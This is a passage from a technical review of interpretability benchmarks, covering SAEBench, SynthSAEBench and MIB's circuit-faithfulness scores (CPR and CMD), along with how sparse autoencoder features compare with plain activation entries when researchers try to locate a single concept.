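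*SAEBench* (2025) scores dictionaries by testing, among other things, whether a few features are enough to classify texts, whether a language model can describe the features, and whether changing features can remove a piece of knowledge from the model. None of these tests checks a connection between two features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the benchmark's metrics as proxies for quality. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks relying on language models are too noisy to tell improved SAEs apart, and they use synthetic data with known features instead. In their tests, one kind of SAE improved its reconstruction without learning the true features.

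Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, do score circuits, but their nodes are attention heads, MLPs and single entries of activation vectors. The benchmark calculates ablation faithfulness $f$ for circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges that a circuit $C_k$ contains, and combines the results in two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

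CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so its ideal is 0. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges make up only 1 per cent of the range of $k$, so both scores depend little on circuits small enough to read. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it would still have a nearly perfect CMD of about 0.01. RelP also did well, with an average CMD of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, matching the best earlier method.

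SAE features appear only in the benchmark's other track, which tests whether researchers can locate a single concept. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 has to carry a one. If researchers have found where the model represents the carry, replacing that representation with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

In these tests, SAE features did no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. One concept was the position of the correct option in a set of multiple-choice science questions. In Gemma-2-2B, interventions on selected SAE features gave the expected answer 54 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63 per cent for selected plain entries and 76 per cent for directions trained specifically for the concept. This is evidence against using SAE features to isolate a concept at one place, but it doesn't test the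 edges of a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that kept the same two tracks.

Extending the circuit track to features would require a new measure of size. The track currently counts a circuit that includes some fraction of a component's neurons as including the same fraction of its edges. Under the same rule, 100 features from a dictionary of 10,000 would count as 1 per cent of a component, while 100 from a dictionary of a million would count as 0.01 per cent. A larger dictionary would therefore make a circuit look smaller without making it easier to read.
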